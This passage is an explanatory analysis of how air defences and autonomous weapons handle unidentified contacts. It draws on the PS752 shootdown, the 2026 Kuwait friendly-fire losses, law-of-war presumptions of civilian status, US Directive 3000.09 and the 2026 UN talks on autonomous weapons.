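- Hajizadeh had suggested either a clogged network or jamming. The team found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more consistent with the facts. Either the link lacked capacity or the people at the other end had too much to process. Iran did not explain what backup existed.
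- Four airliners left the airport after the unit's reported move at 04:54 and before PS752. If the operator had asked about them, as the procedure required, his command should have noticed that they appeared in the wrong place. Iran says that the unit was on standby until five minutes before PS752 took off, which Canada doubts. If Iran is right, those flights gave the unit no chance to find the error.
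- Iran did not show where the missile unit stood in the chain that carried civil flight data. *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the Canadian report, notes that the civil-military coordination centre had data on PS752. Iran offered no account of how they would have reached the operator.

Canada objects more broadly that Iran blamed one operator for a danger that senior officials had created. Those officials put missile units on alert beside a working airport, and their only precaution for departing flights was to require military approval before the engines started. That approval protected the airliner only if whoever gave it could notify the missile units.

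Neither government was neutral. Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft. Canada had lost 55 citizens, intended to seek reparations and relied partly on classified information. But Canada's objection about the missing link between flight data and the battery does not depend on that information, because Iran itself reported that the airliner was authorised and that a centre knew about it but the operator did not.

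An answer could still have helped after the first launch. *Other Claims*, another chapter of the report, says missile experts told the Canadian team that the operator could probably have stopped a missile from hitting by ending its radar guidance. The first missile was in the air for about 17 seconds, and another 13 passed before the second launch. Crews should therefore keep a query open after firing, though the answer has to come much faster than the late cease-fire order to Gettysburg.

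### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

A query can also return a wrong answer. One former pilot has suggested that this may have caused the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, but the official record has too little detail to test the idea.

US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences that day for the loss of three US F-15s during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and said that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident (CENTCOM, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). Kuwait's defence ministry said that it had "confronted a number of hostile aerial targets" around dawn, and later said that several US aircraft had crashed. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that in September the US Congressional Research Service counted all three as friendly-fire losses. That count supports the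 friendly-fire classification but does not explain the mistake. Neither government appears to have published the investigation's findings.

The Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles, citing three unnamed people familiar with initial reports. The War Zone could not independently confirm this (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, 2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites other unnamed sources who also suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18, but Central Command declined to comment. An unauthenticated video seems to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E, which would mean the pilot fired within visual range.

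In an interview on Iranian state television on 17 June, three men with hidden faces said they had bombed a US Army camp in Kuwait from two F-5 fighters, flying below 50 feet. They claimed the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the American jets. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reported the claim for Janes and noted that the account of a single Kuwaiti fighter was still uncorroborated. Central Command's statement mentions Iranian aircraft but does not link them to the mistake, and Iran has an interest in taking credit.

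None of these accounts establishes whether the Kuwaiti pilot asked anyone about the jets. In The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), a former F/A-18 pilot said that ground controllers might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, so that he saw what he expected to see, but called even this "bordering on implausible". The War Zone also considered it highly improbable that anyone would make the same mistake three times at close range.

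But a single mistake may have led to all three shots. Suppose a controller wrongly calls a friendly formation hostile once in 100 cases. The chance of three independent errors is one in a million. If one wrong answer covers the whole formation and the pilot acts on it, the chance of losing all three jets is one in 100. Looking at the aircraft should give the pilot an opportunity to correct the error, but visual identification can also fail. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots visually misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq as hostile and shot them down, killing 26 people.

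A headquarters that answers "hostile" should give its evidence and name the tracks it has checked. The software should not apply that answer to neighbouring aircraft without indicating that it has done so. If the headquarters knows only that an enemy raid is under way, that justifies raising the prior probability that a contact is hostile, but it does not identify the contact.

US investigators were also considering whether friendly fire caused the loss of an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, according to unnamed sources in The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter*.

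### Hold fire, or let the local unit decide

When a query fails, the system needs a rule chosen beforehand. The rule can be to hold fire until the link returns, or to let the local unit decide on its own evidence. Iran's written rule was to hold fire. US doctrine for units cut off from headquarters lets the unit's commander decide within existing orders. The isolated Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 also decided for itself.

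The better rule depends partly on how many contacts are hostile when links fail. Suppose queries fail for 1,000 contacts over a long period, and a local crew would fire on 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly on 10% of the others. The figures are invented:

| Rule | Raid: 200 of 1,000 hostile | Quiet period: 20 of 1,000 hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0 false engagements, 200 missed threats | 0 false engagements, 20 missed threats |
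| Local unit decides | 80 false engagements, 20 missed threats | 98 false engagements, 2 missed threats |

In the raid, deciding locally does less harm unless a false engagement is more than 2.25 times as bad as a missed threat. In the quiet period, holding does less harm unless a missed threat is more than about 5.4 times as bad as a false engagement. A commander who considers the two errors equally bad would therefore decide locally in the raid and hold in the quiet period.

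The reason for the failure matters too. If an enemy is jamming the link, or a raid has overloaded it, the situation may resemble the first column. A radio that breaks when no attack is under way belongs in the second. The crew may not be able to tell which has happened, and tension alone does not show that a raid is under way. Iran was expecting an American counterattack when the operator fired on PS752, but none was under way.

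The case for letting the crew decide alone also depends on its equipment working. If a misaligned radar raised the crew's error rate on non-hostile contacts from 10% to 50%, the crew would make 490 false engagements in the quiet period. Letting the crew decide would then be better only if a missed threat were more than 27 times as bad as a false engagement. A unit should lose its permission to decide alone if it fails a recent check of its alignment, IFF and codes.

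An enemy who knows what the defenders do when they lose contact with command can exploit that rule by jamming the link. Jamming protects an attack if the defenders always hold fire, and makes them more likely to shoot down their own aircraft if they always decide locally. A backup channel reduces both risks, provided that it doesn't depend on the same antenna, relay or officer as the first.

Software can enforce a hold more reliably than a written order can, by refusing to launch without a valid authorisation. This lock would have stopped the operator near Tehran, but it would also stop a crew from defending itself against a real missile while the link was down. At the other extreme, a system that fires unless someone objects would fire when the link was down, because no objection could reach it.

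A reasonable compromise when the link fails is to hold fire unless a contact flies like a missile and is heading for a defended place. The criteria should include measurements that the suspected fault cannot distort. The alignment error near Tehran changed the airliner's apparent direction but should not have hidden its climb. A test that required a cruise missile to be flying low and level, or descending, might have excluded the airliner.

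Headquarters can also send some information before operators ask for it. According to the timeline in Canada's report, the military cleared PS752 to start its engines almost 20 minutes before the first launch. If headquarters had automatically alerted every battery at that moment, the operator would have known to expect an airliner leaving the airport. When none appeared in the right direction, he would have had a reason to suspect his own equipment, even with the link down.

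## What the law requires when identity is in doubt

A crew may question command, allies and the contact itself and still not know what the contact is. The law of war then requires attackers to do everything feasible to find out. If they still doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. The treaty containing these duties gives no figure for how much doubt is enough, and national manuals differ widely. Self-defence rules also let forces fire on some contacts without identifying them, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

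### The presumptions

The main source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Four of its provisions apply directly to doubtful contacts:

| Provision | Subject | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | A person who may be a civilian | In case of doubt, the attacker must consider the person a civilian |
| Article 52(3) | An object that normally has a civilian purpose, such as a house or school | In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that it is not contributing to military action |
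| Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Any intended target | Those who plan or decide on the attack must do everything feasible to verify that it is a lawful target |
| Article 57(2)(b) | An attack about to start or under way | The attacker must cancel or suspend it if the target turns out not to be a military one |

The presumption about objects is narrow. It covers doubt about how an object is being used, once the attacker knows that civilians normally use that kind of object. It therefore applies to a school bus seen on camera, but the wording of Article 52(3) does not settle whether it applies to a moving radar contact that could be a bus or an armoured carrier. The duty to verify still applies to that contact, and so does the presumption about persons if there may be people inside.

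### What verification involves

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides verification into four tasks. For a drone hunting mobile rocket launchers, they would be:

1. Gather information about the object and its surroundings.
2. Assess how reliable that information is.
3. Decide whether an object of this kind is a lawful target.
4. Confirm that the object about to be hit is the one that the earlier steps were about.

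The duty applies to each individual object. As Sari puts it, knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

The word "feasible" limits the duty. The states that negotiated the treaty considered requiring planners to "ensure" that targets were military, but rejected that wording as unrealistic. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available, the danger to the attacker's own forces and competing demands on reconnaissance. When there is time to check, a hold can therefore be a legal duty as well as a sensible precaution. In the earlier example, a camera check took 40 seconds and the slow drone left 260 seconds. Unless a more urgent task needed the camera, the crew would struggle to argue that the check was not feasible. They would have a much better argument for skipping some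 checks if a missile left them only 50 seconds.

Verification also has to stay current. Norway's military manual, which Sari cites, requires attackers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a target once the unit moves elsewhere. Software therefore needs a rule for when labels expire, because a track correctly labelled hostile an hour ago may now belong to something else.

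At the negotiations, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. Sari reports that most states now interpret the duties more broadly. Under the British manual, even a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative is responsible if he has some discretion over the attack. An officer who chooses a system's default label before a mission also has that discretion, even though the system has not yet detected the contact.

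### Aircraft and merchant ships

Additional Protocol I mainly protects civilians on land. Article 49(3) leaves the separate rules for fighting at sea and in the air largely unchanged, and Article 57(4) adds a general duty to take "all reasonable precautions" in such fighting to avoid civilian losses. Two manuals by expert groups set out the details. Neither is a treaty, but military lawyers use both as guides to the existing law.

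The *San Remo Manual* (1994) covers war at sea. A warship may attack an enemy merchant ship only if the merchant ship is a military objective, for example because it is carrying troops or actively resisting a search. If a neutral merchant ship is merely suspected of carrying contraband, the warship must first warn it, and may attack only if the merchant ship clearly and intentionally refuses to stop. The manual also lists craft that are exempt from attack while they keep to their innocent role, including civil airliners and ships carrying only civilian passengers. If an attacker doubts whether such a craft is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

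The *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009) has a similar presumption for airliners. It also requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify that any aircraft in flight is a military objective before they attack it. The relevant evidence includes the aircraft's appearance, answers to radio warnings, IFF codes, height and speed, and information from air traffic control. According to Sari, the commentary calls for sources that are up to date and reliable by the standards of sound military practice.

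Like the presumption for objects on land, these presumptions help when the crew recognises an aircraft as an airliner but suspects it of a military role. They help less when an unknown radar contact might be an airliner, so the duty to verify matters more. The *San Remo Manual* therefore recommends that warships continuously receive civil flight plans and transponder codes. The airport and the battery had no link of this kind when Iran shot down Flight PS752.

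The rule is stricter outside armed conflict. Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, while preserving their rights under the UN Charter.

### Which states accept these rules

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan have not. Some of its rules still bind them as customary law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as legally required. The duty to verify is widely accepted as one of these rules, while the presumption of civilian status is more disputed.

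Some states attached qualifications when they joined the treaty. When the United Kingdom ratified it in 1998, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available information, and that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. France made a similar statement about the safety of its forces. A British or French officer facing a possible attacker therefore has an express legal argument for weighing the danger, though neither declaration removes the duty to verify.

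The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. For years the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Since a revision in July 2023, the manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

This moved the American position closer to that of its allies without adopting the treaty's wording. The treaty protects a person whenever there is doubt, but under the revised manual the presumption ends when the information "indicates" a military objective, even if some doubt remains. The manual does rule out some weak inferences. Sari notes that being a man of military age is not alone a sufficient basis for attack.

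### How much doubt protects a contact

No treaty defines the doubt that triggers the presumption. Sari collects several competing standards:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| The Red Cross commentary on the treaty | Seek more information even if there is only slight doubt |
| United Kingdom | The presumption applies in cases of substantial doubt |
| Norway | The target must be more likely than not to be lawful |
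| France and Spain | The attacker needs reasonable certainty |
| United States | The attacker needs an honest, good-faith belief, not mere speculation |

Only Norway's standard translates directly into a probability, which must be above 50%. If every contact in that airspace that isn't hostile is civilian, the earlier contact with a 71% chance of being hostile passes Norway's test, but the Red Cross commentary would require the crew to look for more information. We cannot tell from the wording alone whether a 29% chance of killing civilians is "substantial", or whether 71% is "reasonable certainty".

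The Norwegian test is clear, but it permits many errors near its threshold. A commander who fired on 100 contacts, each 51% likely to be a lawful target, would expect 49 of them not to be lawful targets. The slight-doubt standard is too strict. Sari reports that many lawyers reject it as unrealistic because wartime intelligence is rarely complete. The standard is easier to defend if it only requires a crew to keep checking when it has time.

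Sari argues that the certainty required depends on the military advantage of the attack and the harm that a misidentification would do, so it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold. The expert manual on air warfare sets a similar test, which is whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hold back.

A sliding standard resembles the firing threshold in the earlier loss table, but it needs a minimum. If a missed threat is four times as bad as a false engagement, then under the loss table the system should fire on a contact that is 29% likely to be hostile. If the remaining 71% is the chance that the contact is civilian, firing fails the Norwegian test. It is also hard to see how an American commander could honestly believe that the contact was a military target. A system designer should therefore use the loss table only to choose among lawful thresholds,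 however bad a missed threat would be.

### Whether a machine's score can express doubt

Lawyers also disagree about whether software may apply the presumption at all. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, thinks software cannot reliably do so for people. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes a person's legal status as contextual and qualitative, and says no one can reduce it to "mathematical formulae or numerical values" in a weapon's target profile. A target profile is the stored description, such as a shape or a radar signature, that a weapon compares with its sensor data.

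Sari disagrees, arguing that the presumption prescribes what must happen when information falls short but leaves open who or what applies it. On this view, a machine complies if it withholds fire whenever its confidence is below a set level. Whether a reasonable commander would accept that level is a question about the quality of the design. Sari acknowledges the contrary view of Damian Copeland, another legal scholar, who argues that words such as "doubt" and "recognise" clearly refer to human thought, so a state may insist that a person decide whether there is doubt.

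Sari has the better argument on the text, since the articles prescribe a result and do not mention the method. But a lawful threshold is little use if the score compared with it measures the wrong thing, as with the softmax score that made a medical delivery drone look like an attack drone. The law judges the crew on the information reasonably available to them, and a score that ignored a known fault in the defender's IFF equipment would leave out some of that information.

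A useful score would estimate the chance that a particular object is a lawful target now. Testers would also have to show that, in conditions like those of the coming battle, about nine in ten contacts scored at 90% are lawful targets. Nobody can run that test in advance for an enemy who changes tactics.

The task is easier for some targets than others. Sari compares two kinds of weapon based on Israeli products. One, like the Harpy, searches an area for radar emissions and compares them with a library of hostile air defence radars. The emission it detects also makes the object a target, and the weapon breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. The other, like the SPICE-250 guided bomb, recognises vehicles from visual features it has learned. It uses appearance to infer military status, so its score is only as reliable as the link between the two.

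### An unidentified vehicle

Suppose a drone is watching a road behind enemy lines, and its software correctly classifies a vehicle as a utility truck with 99% confidence. On this road, 10 such trucks carry soldiers or ammunition and 30 carry civilians. The chance that this one is a lawful target is therefore 25%, however high the software's confidence about the vehicle type. Because people normally use utility trucks for civilian purposes, the presumption of civilian use applies.

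The truck then stops at a known ammunition store. Such a stop is eight times as likely for a military truck as for a civilian one, so the probability that the truck is military rises to 73%. That meets the Norwegian standard but may not meet the French or Spanish one. An intercepted radio message pointing to this truck, ten times as likely if the truck is military, would raise the probability to 96%, provided the two pieces of evidence are independent. The Danish manual, which Sari cites, calls for several types of information, preferably independent.

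Even a label assigned with 96% confidence can soon be out of date. As the ICRC points out, a civilian vehicle requisitioned to take soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it is doing so. An hour later, the same vehicle may be taking a family away from the fighting. A tank's status changes much less because it is a military objective by nature.

A weapon that selects trucks by itself raises a further problem because the person who activates it does not know which truck it will find. In the ICRC's view, using such a weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. On this road, where three in four trucks are civilian, this view would rule out a weapon that selects by shape. A human operator with the same drone could still lawfully attack an individual truck after enough checks.

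### An unidentified person

For people, the presumption does not depend on what they normally do. If the drone's camera shows someone walking with a long object that could be a rifle or a farm tool, Article 50(1) protects that person while the doubt lasts. Identifying the object as a rifle may not resolve the doubt, because civilians in many war zones carry rifles for their own protection. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether they are doing so can depend on their motive, which a camera cannot show. In an example from the ICRC, someone who steals weapons from a military base is participating directly if the theft is meant to help the enemy, but not if it is for personal gain.

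Even a person known to be a soldier may not be a lawful target, because the law prohibits attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or whose wounds have left them defenceless. Suppose the software assigns a 90% probability that a figure is an enemy soldier, but one in five enemy soldiers on that part of the battlefield is surrendering or defenceless from wounds. The chance that the figure is a lawful target is then 72%, but a classifier trained only to distinguish soldiers from civilians would output 90%.

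The evidence needed to resolve the doubt is difficult to collect. The ICRC notes that a soldier who puts down a weapon to surrender can look to a sensor much like one about to raise a weapon and fire. States also disagree about the white flag, which some treat as a surrender and others as a request to talk. A human observer can misread these signs too, but can often wait, call out or watch what the person does next. For an autonomous system, not firing on an unidentified person is the only default consistent with both the presumption of civilian status and the protection of wounded soldiers.

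### Why the presumption does not protect friendly forces

These rules protect civilians and others whom the law shields. They did not protect the crew of the British Tornado that a Patriot missile hit in 2003, because the crew were combatants in a military aircraft. Article 49(1) defines attacks as acts of violence "against the adversary", so the treaty's rules on attacks do not clearly cover a mistaken shot at an ally. Friendly forces rely mainly on military doctrine for protection: rules of engagement, weapons control status, IFF procedures and return routes.

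A system that tests only whether a contact is civilian could pass its legal check and still shoot down a friendly aircraft. Suppose an aircraft is 70% likely to be an enemy military aircraft, 28% likely to be a friendly one and 2% likely to be civilian. It is 98% likely to be military, which might meet any of the national standards on civilian status, but only 70% likely to be hostile. The software needs a separate test for each risk, and a contact should have to pass both before anyone fires on it.

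A joint force commander can relax the identification criteria set by doctrine and accept more danger to friendly aircraft, but cannot waive the legal protection of civilians in the same way. The commander may have the power to label unidentified contacts hostile by default in airspace that contains only military aircraft, but that default may be unlawful in the same airspace once civil flights resume.

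### Hostile act and hostile intent

Armed forces do not always have to know who a contact is before firing on it. American rules of engagement distinguish forces that a senior authority has declared hostile, which troops may attack once they have identified them, from contacts that become targets through their conduct. The *Standing Rules of Engagement* (2005) define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or others under their protection. They define hostile intent as the threat of an imminent use of force. Either one allows a unit to fire in self-defence, regardless of the contact's nationality.

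When a missile is seconds from a ship, the crew doesn't need to know which militia launched it before shooting it down. The missile's conduct justifies the shot, and its label can correctly remain "unknown". Software should record the label and the conduct separately, so that nobody later mistakes a self-defence engagement for a positive identification.

Lawyers disagree about how broadly to interpret hostile intent. Under the American rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous. On a broad reading, an aircraft that ignores warnings and flies towards a ship may be showing hostile intent well before it can launch a weapon. Supporters of this reading argue that a ship that waits for certainty may take the first hit, as USS Stark did. Critics argue that intent must be inferred from behaviour, and innocent people can behave in the same ways. The captain of USS Vincennes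 inferred hostile intent from an aircraft's course and its failure to respond, though an airliner could also have flown that course without responding.

A related dispute is whether self-defence sets aside the ordinary duty to verify. The text of Additional Protocol I weighs against this in an armed conflict between states bound by it. The ICRC points out that the Protocol's definition of attacks covers violence "whether in offence or in defence", so a defensive shot at the enemy is still an attack. Self-defence can shorten the time for verification and make a given level of doubt more acceptable, but it does not permit a crew to skip an easy check. A truck that is about to ram a checkpoint is a military objective because of how it is being used at that moment. The soldiers need a reasonable belief about that use, even if they never learn who is driving.

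To write "hostile intent" into software, an engineer has to define it with measurements such as speed, heading and distance. An aircraft coming in to land can meet that definition, as the Tornado did. A test is much safer if it is based on conduct that few innocent contacts share, such as launching a missile, rather than on approach alone.

### Directive 3000.09

The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately flexible.

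The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as firing on something that commanders or operators did not intend as a target. Developers must minimise the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to one. They must also test weapons under realistic conditions and against enemies who adapt. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or obtain further input from the operator.

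The definition covers a friendly jet as well as a civilian truck, so it is wider than the presumptions in Additional Protocol I. It may still miss the errors that a hostile default produces. If an operator deliberately sets a system to fire on all unknown contacts and it fires on a friendly drone, the system has followed its instructions, and a tester could argue that the engagement was not a failure. The directive does not prescribe a default label that would prevent this.

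Its rule on lost links is more specific. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected. If such a weapon is on an uncrewed aircraft or vessel and its communications degrade or fail, it must not select and engage new targets by itself. It therefore may not attack an unidentified contact that appears after the link drops. Fully autonomous weapons do not need the link to choose a target, so the rule cannot work the same way for them, and the limits on time and area matter more.

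Senior officials must review and approve some systems before development and again before use. The directive exempts several kinds, including operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks by targeting objects such as missiles. This exemption covers much of automated air defence, but not autonomous weapons that select people as targets.

In 2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. Sari's paper, whose latest references date from August 2026, still relies on the 2023 edition. Just Security recommends tightening the definition of a "specific target group", which an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. In its example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the swarm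 may hunt for them one by one. To do so, the drones would have to determine whether each tank was one of the originals, which is the identification problem the operator's selection was supposed to settle.

### A reported change in US targeting doctrine

The Pentagon also revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, and officials approved the revision in April 2026. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, for a story that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine's new chapter on the future describes a move from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

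The passage describes a possible future and does not authorise a particular weapon. The same document warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

If the armed forces made the change, the default label would matter more, since a person's inaction would no longer prevent a shot. Doctrine also cannot alter the duty to verify. Sari argues that, other things being equal, the law requires people to take part in verification when they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine can. Sari would let the machine do all four verification tasks if it is good enough and the military disadvantage of involving people would be far greater than the protection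 they added.

### What the ICRC wants

The ICRC regards an attack by an autonomous weapon as starting when someone activates the weapon. On this view, that person must be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active.

Sari objects that nobody can verify a target that the weapon has not yet found. If only humans may make the legal assessment, and they cannot finish it before activation because there is no target yet to assess, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, which the ICRC does not claim. This is a real difficulty in the legal theory, but the ICRC reduces it in practice by narrowing what a weapon can encounter. If only enemy missiles can enter the area, the person who switches on the system knows enough about every possible target to make the assessment.

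The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships, and only in places without civilians. The treaty would also limit how long and over what area they operate, and require human supervision. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC repeated its call for a ban on targeting people and warned that such weapons might spread to police work (ICRC, 2026).

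Under these rules, the law would largely settle the default for autonomous weapons, which could not target an unidentified person or truck. Air defence is the hard case because, although missiles are military by nature, a battery beside a working airport operates where civilians are present. A strict version of the ICRC's proposal would force a government either to close the airspace or to have a person select each of the battery's targets. Closing the airspace around Tehran would have saved Flight PS752, but a closure would be a serious hardship for a city under attack for months.

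### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of government experts agreed by consensus on the elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding, according to a transcript from the UN (2026).

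The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but did not give them a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

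Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations the month before.

The June 2026 draft under discussion would leave the treatment of unidentified contacts largely open. It requires weapons to comply with existing law and people to exercise judgement and control suited to the context, but it does not specify which parts of verification a machine may perform. Sari, who examined the draft, thinks the standard for human judgement and control will remain "an empty shell" until states specify those parts. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block agreement on this question.
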